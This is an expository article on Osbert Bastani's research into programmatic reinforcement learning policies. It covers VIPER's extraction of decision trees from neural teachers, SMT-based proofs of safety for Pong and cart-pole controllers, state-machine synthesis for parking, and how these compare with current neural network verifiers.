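# Osbert Bastani's work on programmatic policies and program synthesis for reinforcement learning

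## What a programmatic policy is, and the case for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a deep neural network, but in programmatic reinforcement learning it is a short program, such as a decision tree or a state machine.

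Osbert Bastani, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked on such policies since 2018, when he was still at MIT. His most frequent co-author on the subject is Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, who specializes in constructing programs automatically. Jeevana Priya Inala led the work on state machines at MIT and later moved to Microsoft Research. Yewen Pu and Zenna Tavares, both then at MIT, each co-wrote one of the main papers. The group makes its fullest case in *Interpretable, Verifiable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning via Program Synthesis* (Bastani, Inala and Solar-Lezama, 2022), a chapter that grew out of a July 2020 workshop on explainable AI.

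### A car in a tight parking space

The running example in that chapter comes from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020). A car stands between two stationary cars and has to reach the adjacent lane without hitting either. The state consists of the position of the car's centre $(x, y)$, its heading $\theta$, and the distance $d$ between the two stationary cars. An action consists of a velocity and a steering angle, and standard equations of vehicle motion then give the car's next position. The car can simply drive out if $d$ is large, but has to move forwards and backwards first if $d$ is small.

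The reward comes from two written conditions. A function $\varphi_S$ is positive whenever the car is in an unsafe state, and a function $\varphi_G$ is positive whenever the car is away from its goal. For a run through the states $x_0, \dots, x_N$ the reward is

$$R = -\max(0, \varphi_G(x_N)) - \sum_{n=0}^{N} \max(0, \varphi_S(x_n)).$$

The best possible score is therefore zero, which the car gets only if it ends at the goal and is never unsafe along the way. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected reward in some class $\Pi$ of policies. Programmatic reinforcement learning has the same objective, but the policies in $\Pi$ are programs.

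Often the agent sees only part of the state, which is called partial observation. A parked car, for example, may have sensors only for the gaps in front and behind. Partial observation affects the form of the policy, because a policy without memory must respond to the same readings in the same way every time. If the car is midway between its neighbours, the readings may not show whether it was moving forward or backward. A policy that sees the full state does not in principle need memory, though Bastani, Inala and Solar-Lezama point out that memory can still help with repetitive motions such as walking or swimming.

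### The same job as a program

A neural policy for the parking car takes in the observed numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic with (typically) thousands of learned weights, and puts out a velocity and a steering angle. Nobody can point to the weight that makes the car reverse. The program that Inala and her co-authors' method found for the same job comes, in plain words, to this:

```
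repeat:
    drive forward and left until the gap in front is 0.31 or less
        (once the car can clear the space, leave the loop)
    drive backward and right until the gap behind is 0.33 or less
then drive forward and right until the car is parallel to the lane
```

A search produced these lines, but people decided what kinds of line it could produce by choosing a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language that fixes which programs the search may consider. In the state-machine work of Inala and colleagues, a typical DSL allows an action rule to be either a constant or a correction proportional to how far one observed quantity is from a target. A condition for changing behaviour compares one observed quantity with a number, or joins such comparisons with "and" and "or". The search has to find both the structure (which quantities, which comparisons and how many) and the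 numbers.

This kind of automatic search is called program synthesis. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the classical aim as finding a program in a DSL that satisfies a logical specification. Learning problems seldom have a program that fits every example, so the aim is instead to find the program that scores best on an objective, such as reward or number of errors.

In the talk *Interpretable Machine Learning via Program Synthesis*, Bastani (2023) presented the domain-specific language (DSL) as the main attraction. He argued that most work on interpretable models starts from a fixed family, such as decision trees or sparse linear models, whereas a DSL lets users define a family that suits the problem. His examples were control policies and, in work then under way, a model that predicts how cells splice RNA. In reinforcement learning, these families have included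 programs that process lists of other agents and programs that handle part of the task and leave the rest to a neural network.

A separate group, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), also wrote policies in a DSL. Their paper, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, appeared a month before Bastani's first paper on the subject. The user narrows the language further with a "sketch", a grammar for the general shape of the program. For a simulated racing car, the sketch required the program to switch between PID controllers, a standard kind of control formula that reacts to the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The search had to find when to switch and with what settings. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration, using two of the 29 sensors in its input. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line of the track, the program aims for an engine speed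 of 0.44 (in the simulator's scaled units), and otherwise for 0.40. The two branches are identical except for this target.

### Three claims

In the abstract of his July 2020 talk *Interpretable, Robust, and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani gave three advantages of structured policies over more traditional models: people can understand and debug them more easily, they generalize more robustly to new environments, and they are easier to verify formally. His undated *Research Statement* repeats the list, and *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a monograph Solar-Lezama co-wrote, makes largely the same three claims. Each claim is comparative and needs its own evidence, since a policy can have one of the advantages without the others.

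The claim of **interpretability** is that a person can read the policy, see why it acts as it does, and edit it. The 2022 chapter's main example is of editing, which is the more demanding part. Raising the steering angle in the parking program and lowering the gaps at which the car changes direction made the car leave the space sooner. The chapter adds that there is no straightforward way to make such a change to a neural network, which seems right. But the people reading the program had designed its language, so the example shows little about how well a driving engineer new to the language would do.

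Verma and colleagues say that their language and sketch characterize what they consider interpretable. In this approach, the designer decides at the start what counts as interpretable, and no experiment measures it. But a program in a readable language can still be too long to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes the decision trees of VIPER, Bastani's 2018 method, for this. One can always trace the rules that led to an action, but in a deep tree no person could carry out the computation unaided. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling, caps their depth at four because deeper programs are harder to understand, though they can perform better.

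**Verifiability** is the claim that a tool can prove that the policy has a stated property in a stated model of its environment. The property that comes up most is safety, and the word has a narrow meaning in these papers. Someone writes down a set of safe states $S_{\text{safe}}$, a set of starting states $S_1$, and a function $f$ that gives the next state for every state and action. A policy $\pi$ is safe if every run of $H$ steps that starts in $S_1$ stays in $S_{\text{safe}}$. As a formula:

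$$\left[ s_1 \in S_1 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{H} \big(a_t = \pi(s_t) \wedge s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)\big) \right] \Rightarrow \bigwedge_{t=1}^{H} s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}.$$

To prove that no run of the modelled system can break a condition, a programmer gives the negation of that claim to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the claim is proved. If it finds some, they describe a concrete failure that the programmer can study and repair.

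Bastani, Inala and Solar-Lezama argue that programs are easier to verify because they make heavy use of discrete branches, and a solver can discard whole branches that no run can reach. The standard example is a policy that is linear within each of several regions of the state space, as many decision trees are. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but they have vastly more pieces, so the advantage is one of degree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced VIPER, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) report that verifying their trees scales orders of magnitude better than approaches that work for neural networks. Those trees can have hundreds of nodes, which is manageable for a solver but too many for a human reader to follow. This is one reason to distinguish verifiability from interpretability.

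A proof of safety is only as good as the specification and the model. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies a no-collision condition, so the specification must also require the car to reach its goal. If the model contains two stationary cars and no pedestrians, the proof does not cover pedestrians. The 2022 chapter identifies the model as the main obstacle to larger problems. The solver has to reason about both the policy and the world it acts in, and that world usually takes more than a few lines to describe, even though the policy may not.

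**Generalization**, which the chapter calls robustness, is the claim that a program's structure favours rules that carry over to new cases. Researchers test this by training a policy on one distribution of tasks, measuring it on another, and comparing it with a neural policy that had the same training. Verma and her co-authors trained on one race track and found that their programs transferred more easily to unseen tracks than the neural policies did, although the neural policies performed better overall. Inductive generalization is a special case where the new tasks, such as parking in a narrower space, need more repetitions of a behaviour than any training task did.

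Inala and colleagues explain the expected advantage with two conditions on the class of policies. The class must be realizable, meaning that it contains a policy that is right in every environment, and identifiable, meaning that limited data are enough to single out that policy. A large neural network probably satisfies the first condition, since it could represent the back-and-forth rule. It does badly on the second because it could also represent many other rules that work in the training spaces and fail in tighter ones. A small language with loops can express far fewer such rules. Chaudhuri describes the same effect as regularization, which in machine learning means steering a learner towards some hypotheses over others.

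The argument is good, but identifiability comes from leaving things out of the language, and the designers have to know what can be left out. If they include a loop because they already know that parking needs one, they deserve part of the credit for the program's success, and the comparison with a neural network trained without that hint is not quite fair. If they guess wrong, the language doesn't contain the right policy, and no amount of training will find it. So when a program beats a neural network on new tasks, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from using programs and how much from the designers' knowledge.

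### The cost: a search without gradients

The abstract of Bastani's 2020 talk concedes that learning structured policies "has proven to be challenging". The reason lies in how neural networks learn. A network is a smooth function of its weights $\theta$, so an algorithm can estimate in which direction a small change to every weight would raise the expected reward $J$, take a small step that way, and repeat:

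$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta).$$

Gradient-based optimization works at best partly for a program. A threshold can be moved in small steps, say from 0.31 to 0.32, but replacing "the gap in front" with "the gap behind", or adding a branch, is a discrete change, and there is no gradient to indicate whether it would help. The number of possible changes also grows quickly. Five observed quantities and two directions of comparison give ten simple conditions. Joining two of them by "and" or "or" gives 200 expressions, and attaching a third gives 4,000, not counting the choice of thresholds. Making the program's choices probabilistic can smooth the discrete changes, but Inala and colleagues found that this alone still leaves the search stuck at poor solutions, partly because a short program has so few parameters to adjust.

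The direct alternatives are to enumerate programs up to some size, discarding groups that provably cannot contain the best one, or to edit a program at random, favouring changes that improve its score. Both are slow, and the 2022 chapter lists the amount of computation synthesis requires first among its open problems.

Large language models, which now write code very well, offer a newer way to propose programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) applies them to policies for operating a computer. An agent first attempts the task once, successfully or not. A converter then turns the record of its actions into an initial program, replacing details specific to that task with parameters. Language models judge how the program runs, and another component repairs it after a failure, for a limited number of rounds. This method does not require a gradient through the program. However, the judges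 replace a true reward during learning, so any fault they miss goes unrepaired.

In related recent work, Bastani and his colleagues have used language models to write reward functions, including one for training a robot dog to walk, according to his research statement. In that work the program defines success and is not itself the policy. In the talk *Unlocking the Potential of Coding LLMs*, Bastani (2026) discussed "code actions", in which a language model acts on the outside world by writing and running code, and presented Quasar, a language meant to make such code faster, more secure and more reliable. *Quasar* (2025) separates a program's internal computation from its calls to external tools. The model can write only in a restricted subset of Python, so this work keeps the earlier preference for a restricted language even though it no longer uses the older search methods.

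The reinforcement learning papers of 2018 to 2020 used another way around the missing gradient, imitation learning. This method first trains a teacher that is easy to train, usually a neural network, and then searches for a program, the student, that does what the teacher does. The student only has to match examples of situations and correct actions, which is much easier than discovering good behaviour from reward alone. The approach rests on an idea that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama took from earlier work on compressing neural networks. Large networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent a good answer. If so, a small program may be able to represent a solution that no direct search for small programs would have found.

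A well-known weakness of copying is that small errors compound. Suppose the teacher always drives in the exact centre of the lane, and the student learns from recordings of it. If the student drifts slightly to one side, it reaches a position that appears nowhere in the recordings, so its next action is close to a guess, and it drifts further. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) deals with this by letting the student drive and recording the situations it gets into. For each one, it adds the action the teacher would have taken to the data, then trains the student again. Verma and her co-authors' search does something very similar, because a half-finished steering program may head for a wall that the neural teacher never comes near.

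Even with good data, a teacher may rely on manoeuvres too intricate for any short program to reproduce. Imitating the teacher then leads the student into situations that only the teacher can handle. The remedy is to retrain the teacher towards behaviour that the student can copy.

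## Copying a neural network into a decision tree and proving properties of it

VIPER, the 2018 method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree starts with one comparison, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right. Each answer leads to another comparison or to a leaf, which gives the action. Such trees are hard to train from reward alone. On cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that retrains a tree as the agent practises. After 200,000 practice runs, the older method's average reward was 104.3 out of a possible 200. VIPER reached 200 with a tree of three nodes (one comparison and two leaves).

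### How VIPER builds a tree

DAgger, the imitation method that VIPER extends, gives every disagreement between student and teacher the same weight. But many disagreements hardly matter. If the ball in a game of Pong is far away, the paddle can move either way and still get back in time, whereas a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. VIPER uses two functions to tell these cases apart. The value $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher can expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher makes every decision after that. With $\pi^*$ for the teacher, $R$ for the reward in a state and $P(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the definitions at step $t$ are

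$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s, \pi^*(s), s')\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad Q_t(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

VIPER ignores the dependence on $t$ and gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the cost of taking the worst available action there. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Train a neural teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, and keep its $Q$ function.
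2. Let the current policy act for a number of runs and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the teacher itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each recorded state, and add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the data, picking each pair with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
5. Fit a tree to this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses one comparison at a time.
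6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return the tree that did best in testing.

An invented example shows the effect of the fourth step. A delivery robot has two actions, "go" and "stop". In a corridor the teacher goes, and stopping would lose 1 unit of reward. At the top of a staircase the teacher stops, and going would lose 100. The data contain 50 records of the corridor and one of the staircase. A tree that can give only one answer would match 50 of the 51 records by always choosing "go", and the robot would go down the stairs. VIPER draws the staircase record 100 times as often as any single corridor record, so the staircase makes up about two thirds of the new training set (100 parts in 150). A one-answer tree trained on this set chooses "stop". A tree with one comparison can get both places right.

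With more than two actions, the weight is cruder because VIPER treats every mistake in a state as if it were the worst one. Some teachers have no $Q$ function, only a probability for each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of $Q$, so the weight reflects how much more probable the teacher's choice is than the least likely action.

On the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for plain DAgger. For a score of 20, the smallest trees had 127 and 3,459 nodes, respectively. VIPER therefore needed about six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20.

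### A guarantee that stops short of trees

Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the general method from which they derived VIPER. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and let $T$ be the number of steps in a run. After enough rounds $N$ (the number grows roughly with $T^2$), it is very likely that at least one of the learned policies $\hat\pi$ satisfies

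$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any policy in the student's class achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds, and the last term is constant up to logarithmic factors. DAgger's bound has $uT\varepsilon_N$ in place of $T\varepsilon_N$, where $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If a single mistake can lose the reward from the rest of the run, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound grows with $T^2$. But Q-DAgger's loss already includes the reward lost through mistakes, so its bound is better only if the student is accurate where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

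The paper's example is a corridor with a large reward one step off the path near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The teacher walks left, then turns off the path to reach the large reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher in only one state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. DAgger counts disagreements, so it ranks the first student higher, while Q-DAgger's loss correctly ranks the second higher.

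The proof requires a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Such learners exist for convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, and CART is a heuristic with no such guarantee, so the theorem does not cover VIPER even though VIPER uses the same procedure. Even if the theorem did apply, its guarantee would be weak for a very small tree, because $\varepsilon_N$ is large whenever no tree of that size can match the teacher in the states that matter most.

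### Proving that a Pong player never loses

The most complete proof in the paper concerns a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, and the actions are left, right and stay. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed, and the game ends if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The teacher was a network of 600 neurons, according to slides by Bastani and colleagues. VIPER reduced it to a tree of 31 nodes. Both the network and the tree lasted the full 250 steps in every test run.

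To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The same argument applies after each return, so a proof about a limited number of steps covers a game of any length. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps.

Both the ball's motion and the tree are piecewise linear. The state space therefore splits into regions $S_1, \dots, S_k$, and within region $S_i$ one linear rule $\beta_i$ gives the next state. A single step of the game becomes the formula

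$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \left( s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = \beta_i^{\top} s_{t-1} \right).$$

In words, whichever region the state is in, that region's rule gives the next state. If $\psi_t$ means that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$, the whole claim is

$$\left( \psi_0 \wedge \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t \right) \Rightarrow \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t.$$

Bastani and colleagues' published paper joins the implications in $\phi_t$ with "or" instead of "and". A conference reviewer pointed out that the formula is then true whenever the state lies outside at least one region, which is almost always the case. The formula would therefore let the ball jump anywhere, and the solver would find failures that can't happen in the game. Since the solver proved two versions of the system safe, the error is probably in the printed formula and not in the code.

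Z3, a widely used solver, first found a real failure in which the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball if it starts near the edge of the screen. Fifty flawless test runs had not revealed this. The original network did not fail in this case, so the copying may well have introduced the fault, though Bastani and his colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had others. They found two repairs, which were to add a comparison at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, or to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved each repaired version correct, and every check took just under five seconds.

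Another reviewer asked why anyone would change the paddle instead of the policy. The question is fair, because a longer paddle makes the game easier without changing the policy. The added comparison shows the advantage of trees better, because a person could look at the failure, find the bad rule and override it.

### Cart-pole and Atari Pong

The other proofs cover less. For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the three-node tree keeps the pole close to upright from any start near the centre. But the proof covers only ten steps, while a test run lasts 200. It also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly vertical. No argument like the one for Pong extends the result beyond the tenth step.

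Stability is a stronger property than staying up, because it requires the system to settle at its goal. Neither the first cart-pole tree nor its neural teacher was stable, since the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. Bastani and colleagues therefore changed the teacher to an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller that uses a model of the system. They copied it into a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. To prove stability, they searched for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. Using a polynomial approximation of the motion, they proved stability in 3.9 seconds for every state whose four coordinates are all within 0.03 of the goal. The result is useful for decision trees, but it isn't evidence about copying neural networks, because the teacher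 wasn't one.

Atari Pong's equations of motion were not available, so Bastani and his coauthors checked robustness, a property that does not need them. A policy is robust at a state if no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in any input alters its action. This is easy to compute for a tree because each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the state space, and the largest safe $\varepsilon$ is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. The computation for the 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states, and $\varepsilon$ was between 0.5 and 2.8. They also ran Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, on a network trained to play the same game. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness only means that the action stays the same, so a robust policy can still choose the wrong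 action.

### What the proofs need

A reviewer doubted that the Pong and cart-pole proofs would carry over to practical problems, because they need a full model of the environment. Bastani and colleagues reply that such models exist for most real robots, including sophisticated walking ones. This is true of the robot's body but much less true of the people, vehicles and loose objects around it, which are usually why people want a safety proof.

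The trees also need symbolic inputs, such as the ball's position. The Atari teacher took the screen image as input, but its student took numbers that a separate program had extracted from that image. If the extraction is wrong, a proof about the tree does not guarantee how the whole system behaves. Bastani and his coauthors consider the need for symbolic inputs reasonable in safety-critical systems, since a model of the environment has to be written in terms of such quantities anyway.

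### Neural networks have become easier to verify

In 2018 Bastani and colleagues described verifying neural policies as "typically very inefficient if not infeasible". This is now the most dated part of their argument. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a current tool proves that neural controllers are stable or safe. The user combines the controller, the model of the environment and a function such as a Lyapunov function into one expression that must be positive throughout a box of states. The tool computes a linear function guaranteed to lie below the expression. If this lower bound is positive everywhere in the box, that proves the property. Otherwise the tool splits the box and tries again on the pieces, processing tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

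Li and colleagues list Z3 and sum-of-squares optimization, the technique behind VIPER's stability proof, among the older approaches that scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware. When Bastani and colleagues wrote the VIPER paper, they knew of no way to verify the stability of a neural policy except exhaustive enumeration, but other methods now exist.

The annual competition for these tools had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One standard test uses 45 networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original checks on these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition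 now allows 116 seconds for each check. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The second-placed tool was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, so building a verifier now takes less work too.

The 138-million-parameter network classifies images, however, and verification there checks whether small changes to the pixels alter the label. Proofs about a controller acting in its environment still involve far smaller networks. One set of benchmarks in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. VIPER's trees were verified in 2018 on cart-pole, which has four state variables, and a simplified Pong, which has five, so neural verification now handles systems of about the same size. Ladner and colleagues still call verifying neural controllers an open problem. *Learning Certified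 Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) likewise describes exact verification as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe the tools for checking whether a policy ever picks a bad action in a given region of states as mature. Proofs about whole runs remain limited, because the set of states the tool must consider grows with the number of steps. Most methods also assume that the dynamics are known. Both obstacles also apply to trees, so replacing the network with a tree removes only part of the difficulty.

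Trees still have some advantages. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf does no arithmetic on its inputs, so rounding errors cannot build up as they can in a network. The 2026 competition had to rewrite its rules for network counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding decides whether they count. But the timings against Reluplex are a historical comparison and don't show how large the trees' advantage is today.

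### Verifiable trees and readable trees

If networks can be verified too, the case for trees depends more on whether people can read them. VIPER's larger trees are far too big to read. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify finished trees one edit at a time, and keep an edit only if a statistical test shows that the policy's performance drops by no more than an allowed margin.

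When the tree's size is limited from the start, VIPER often misses the best tree. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) expressed the search for the best tree of a given size as a single optimization problem and used a commercial solver on it. They compared this direct method with VIPER on 13 small problems, allowing at most three comparisons between the root and a leaf. VIPER's teacher was the true optimal policy, so a poor teacher cannot explain the results. Given two hours, the direct method did better on eight problems and equally well on three, while VIPER did better on two.

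Vos and Verwer examined one case in detail, a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes to avoid. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimized tree scored 0.68. VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves on the right-hand side of the grid, which the teacher often crossed but the small tree never reached. The first round of recordings probably contributed, since it comes from the teacher and stays in the data. On a three-dimensional navigation problem, a small tree with seven comparisons did as well as an exact copy of the optimal policy with 68. Vos and Verwer consider the larger tree very complex for a person to understand.

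Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, had already objected that a tree can perform badly when it cannot approximate its teacher. Their test was a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit of distance but has no potholes, and each pothole in the other two subtracts 5 from the reward. A large policy can learn where the potholes are and weave between them. A small tree can't store all the positions and should simply stay in the first lane. VIPER's small trees imitated their teacher's weaving and hit the potholes. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* instead trains the tree for reward under the same size limit, and its trees stayed in the first lane when they were too small to dodge the potholes. *SPOT* (2025) calls this weakness of copying a teacher an "imitation gap", and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) repeats the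 criticism.

These results show a weakness in VIPER that matters mainly when a person has to read the tree, since a larger tree can follow the teacher more closely and still be easy for a solver to check. Vos and Verwer's method has its own limitations. It needs a complete description of the environment, including every state and transition probability, and its running time can grow exponentially. Within two hours, it proved its tree optimal on only seven of the 13 problems. VIPER can learn from a simulator alone, and on the largest problem, tic-tac-toe with 2,424 states, it scored 0.80 while Vos and Verwer's method scored 0.43.

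## Learning state machines that repeat a behaviour

VIPER's decision trees lack the memory that a task like parking can require. Inala and colleagues add a small memory by writing the policy as a state machine. The machine is always in one of a few modes, each with a simple rule for choosing actions, and it switches modes when the agent's observations meet certain conditions.

### The parking machine, mode by mode

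In full, the parking program is a state machine with three working modes:

| Mode | Velocity | Steering angle | Switches when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | front gap ≤ 0.31: to mode 2; $x \le -1.13$: to mode 3 |
| 2. Backward and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | rear gap ≤ 0.33: to mode 1 |
| 3. Forward and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | $\theta \le 1.58$: stop |

The sideways position $x$ decreases as the car moves left. The heading $\theta$ is about 1.57 radians (a right angle) when the car points along the lane.

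The machine starts in mode 1 and alternates between modes 1 and 2, and each round leaves the car further left. When $x$ reaches −1.13, the car can clear the space, so the machine switches to mode 3.

In a tighter space each pass is shorter, so the car needs more of them. The machine does not have to change, because none of its conditions depends on the number of passes or the distance between the two parked cars. But it fails if the gaps in front of and behind the car add up to less than 0.64, because the car is then always within one of its two thresholds and would switch back and forth almost on the spot.

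### Why the machine needs a teacher

For comparison, Inala and colleagues tried to optimize a state machine directly. They replaced each discrete choice, such as which quantity a condition compares, with continuous weights that sum to one, and ran a numerical search on ten threads for up to two hours. The resulting machines did badly even on the training tasks. A machine has so few parameters that it must use the same steering angle for every forward pass from every starting position, so a change that improves the first pass may ruin the third.

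Their own method, adaptive teaching, splits the problem in two. For each starting position $x_k$, the teacher finds a separate sequence $\tau_k$ of actions, such as "forward and left for two seconds, then backward and right for one". The sequence has no loops or conditions, and every segment has its own numbers, so gradient methods work well on it. The student is a single state machine $\pi$ that has to reproduce all the sequences. The two steps are

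$$\tau_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\tau}\; \lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi, x_k), \qquad \pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k \log p(\tau_k \mid \pi, x_k).$$

$R(\tau)$ is the reward, and $p(\tau \mid \pi, x_k)$ is the probability that the current machine would produce the sequence starting from $x_k$. The constant $\lambda$, which was 100 in all the experiments, sets how much reward counts relative to similarity to the machine.

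There are usually many ways out of a parking space. Without the similarity term, the teacher might choose one sweeping turn from one start and five short manoeuvres from another, and no small machine could reproduce both. The term makes the teacher choose, between two equally good sequences, the one closer to what the machine already does. This closeness is a probability that is hard to compute exactly, so the teacher samples sequences from the current machine, keeps the ten best by probability and reward together, and runs a gradient search that favours sequences near those ten.

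The student's difficulty is that the sequences come without labels for the modes. Ten sequences of ten segments each, with four modes to choose from, allow $4^{100}$ labellings. Inala and colleagues use expectation maximization, a standard technique that alternates two easier calculations. The first holds the machine fixed and computes the probability $p_{ki}(m)$ that segment $i$ of sequence $k$ came from mode $m$, judging by its actions and its duration. The second holds these probabilities fixed and refits the machine. The new action setting for a mode is a weighted average of the settings $\alpha_{ki}$ in the segments:

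$$\alpha_m = \frac{\sum_{k,i} p_{ki}(m)\,\alpha_{ki}}{\sum_{k,i} p_{ki}(m)}.$$

Suppose two segments have velocities 2.0 and 2.6 and belong to the forward mode with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The mode's new velocity is then $(0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 2.6)/1.2 = 2.15$.

Switching conditions take more work, since a good one has to become true just when the teacher's segment ends. The search starts from a condition that always holds. It tries each observed quantity both above and below a threshold, sets the threshold numerically, and keeps the comparison that fits best. If the language allows a longer condition, the search adds another comparison in the same way. This greedy procedure avoids listing thousands of combined conditions, but it can miss two comparisons that are useful only together.

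The teacher then starts again from the new machine. In one example with two starting positions, the teacher's sequences had the perfect reward of 0 in both rounds. The machine's most probable runs improved from −0.30 and −0.36 in the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 in the second. Across all tasks, learning took 2 to 13 rounds.

Inala and colleagues derive both steps from one inequality, which holds for any distribution $q$ over sequences:

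$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p(\tau \mid \pi)}\!\left[e^{\lambda R(\tau)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}\!\left[\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi) - \log q(\tau)\right].$$

The left side is high when the machine often produces high-reward runs. The student raises the right side by changing $\pi$, and the teacher raises it by changing $q$. But the teacher uses a single sequence per start instead of a full distribution, and both searches are approximate. The derivation therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it finds the best machine.

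### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

The experiments covered eight control tasks, each with a test setting outside the training range. The last column shows whether an ordinary neural policy also worked in that setting.

| Task | What changes | Training | Test | Modes | Neural policy generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | distance between parked cars | 12–13.5 m | 11–12 m | 3 | no |
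| Quad | length of obstacle course | 40 m | 80 m | 2 | no |
| QuadPO | length of course, obstacles unseen | 60 m | 120 m | 2 | no |
| Cart-pole | duration; pole length | 5 s; 0.5 | 300 s; 1.0 | 2 | no |
| Pendulum | mass | 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | 2 | yes |
| Swimmer | length of body segments | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | yes |
| Acrobot | masses of two links | 0.2–0.5 | 0.5–2 | 2 | yes |
| Mountain Car | engine power (× 10⁻⁴) | 5–15 | 3–5 | 2 | yes |

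Inala and colleagues trained the neural policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for ten million steps. They tried an ordinary network and an LSTM, a network with memory. They trained each method five times and kept the policy that did best on the training tasks. For the first six tasks in the table, the score was the share of 1,000 runs that stayed safe and reached the goal.

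The state machines scored perfectly on four of those six tests. They sometimes crashed on the two quadcopter tasks, but only towards the end of the course. The ordinary networks mostly did well in training and then failed on the harder car, quadcopter and cart-pole tests. The LSTM policies, which have memory, often did badly even in training and generalized worse than the ordinary networks.

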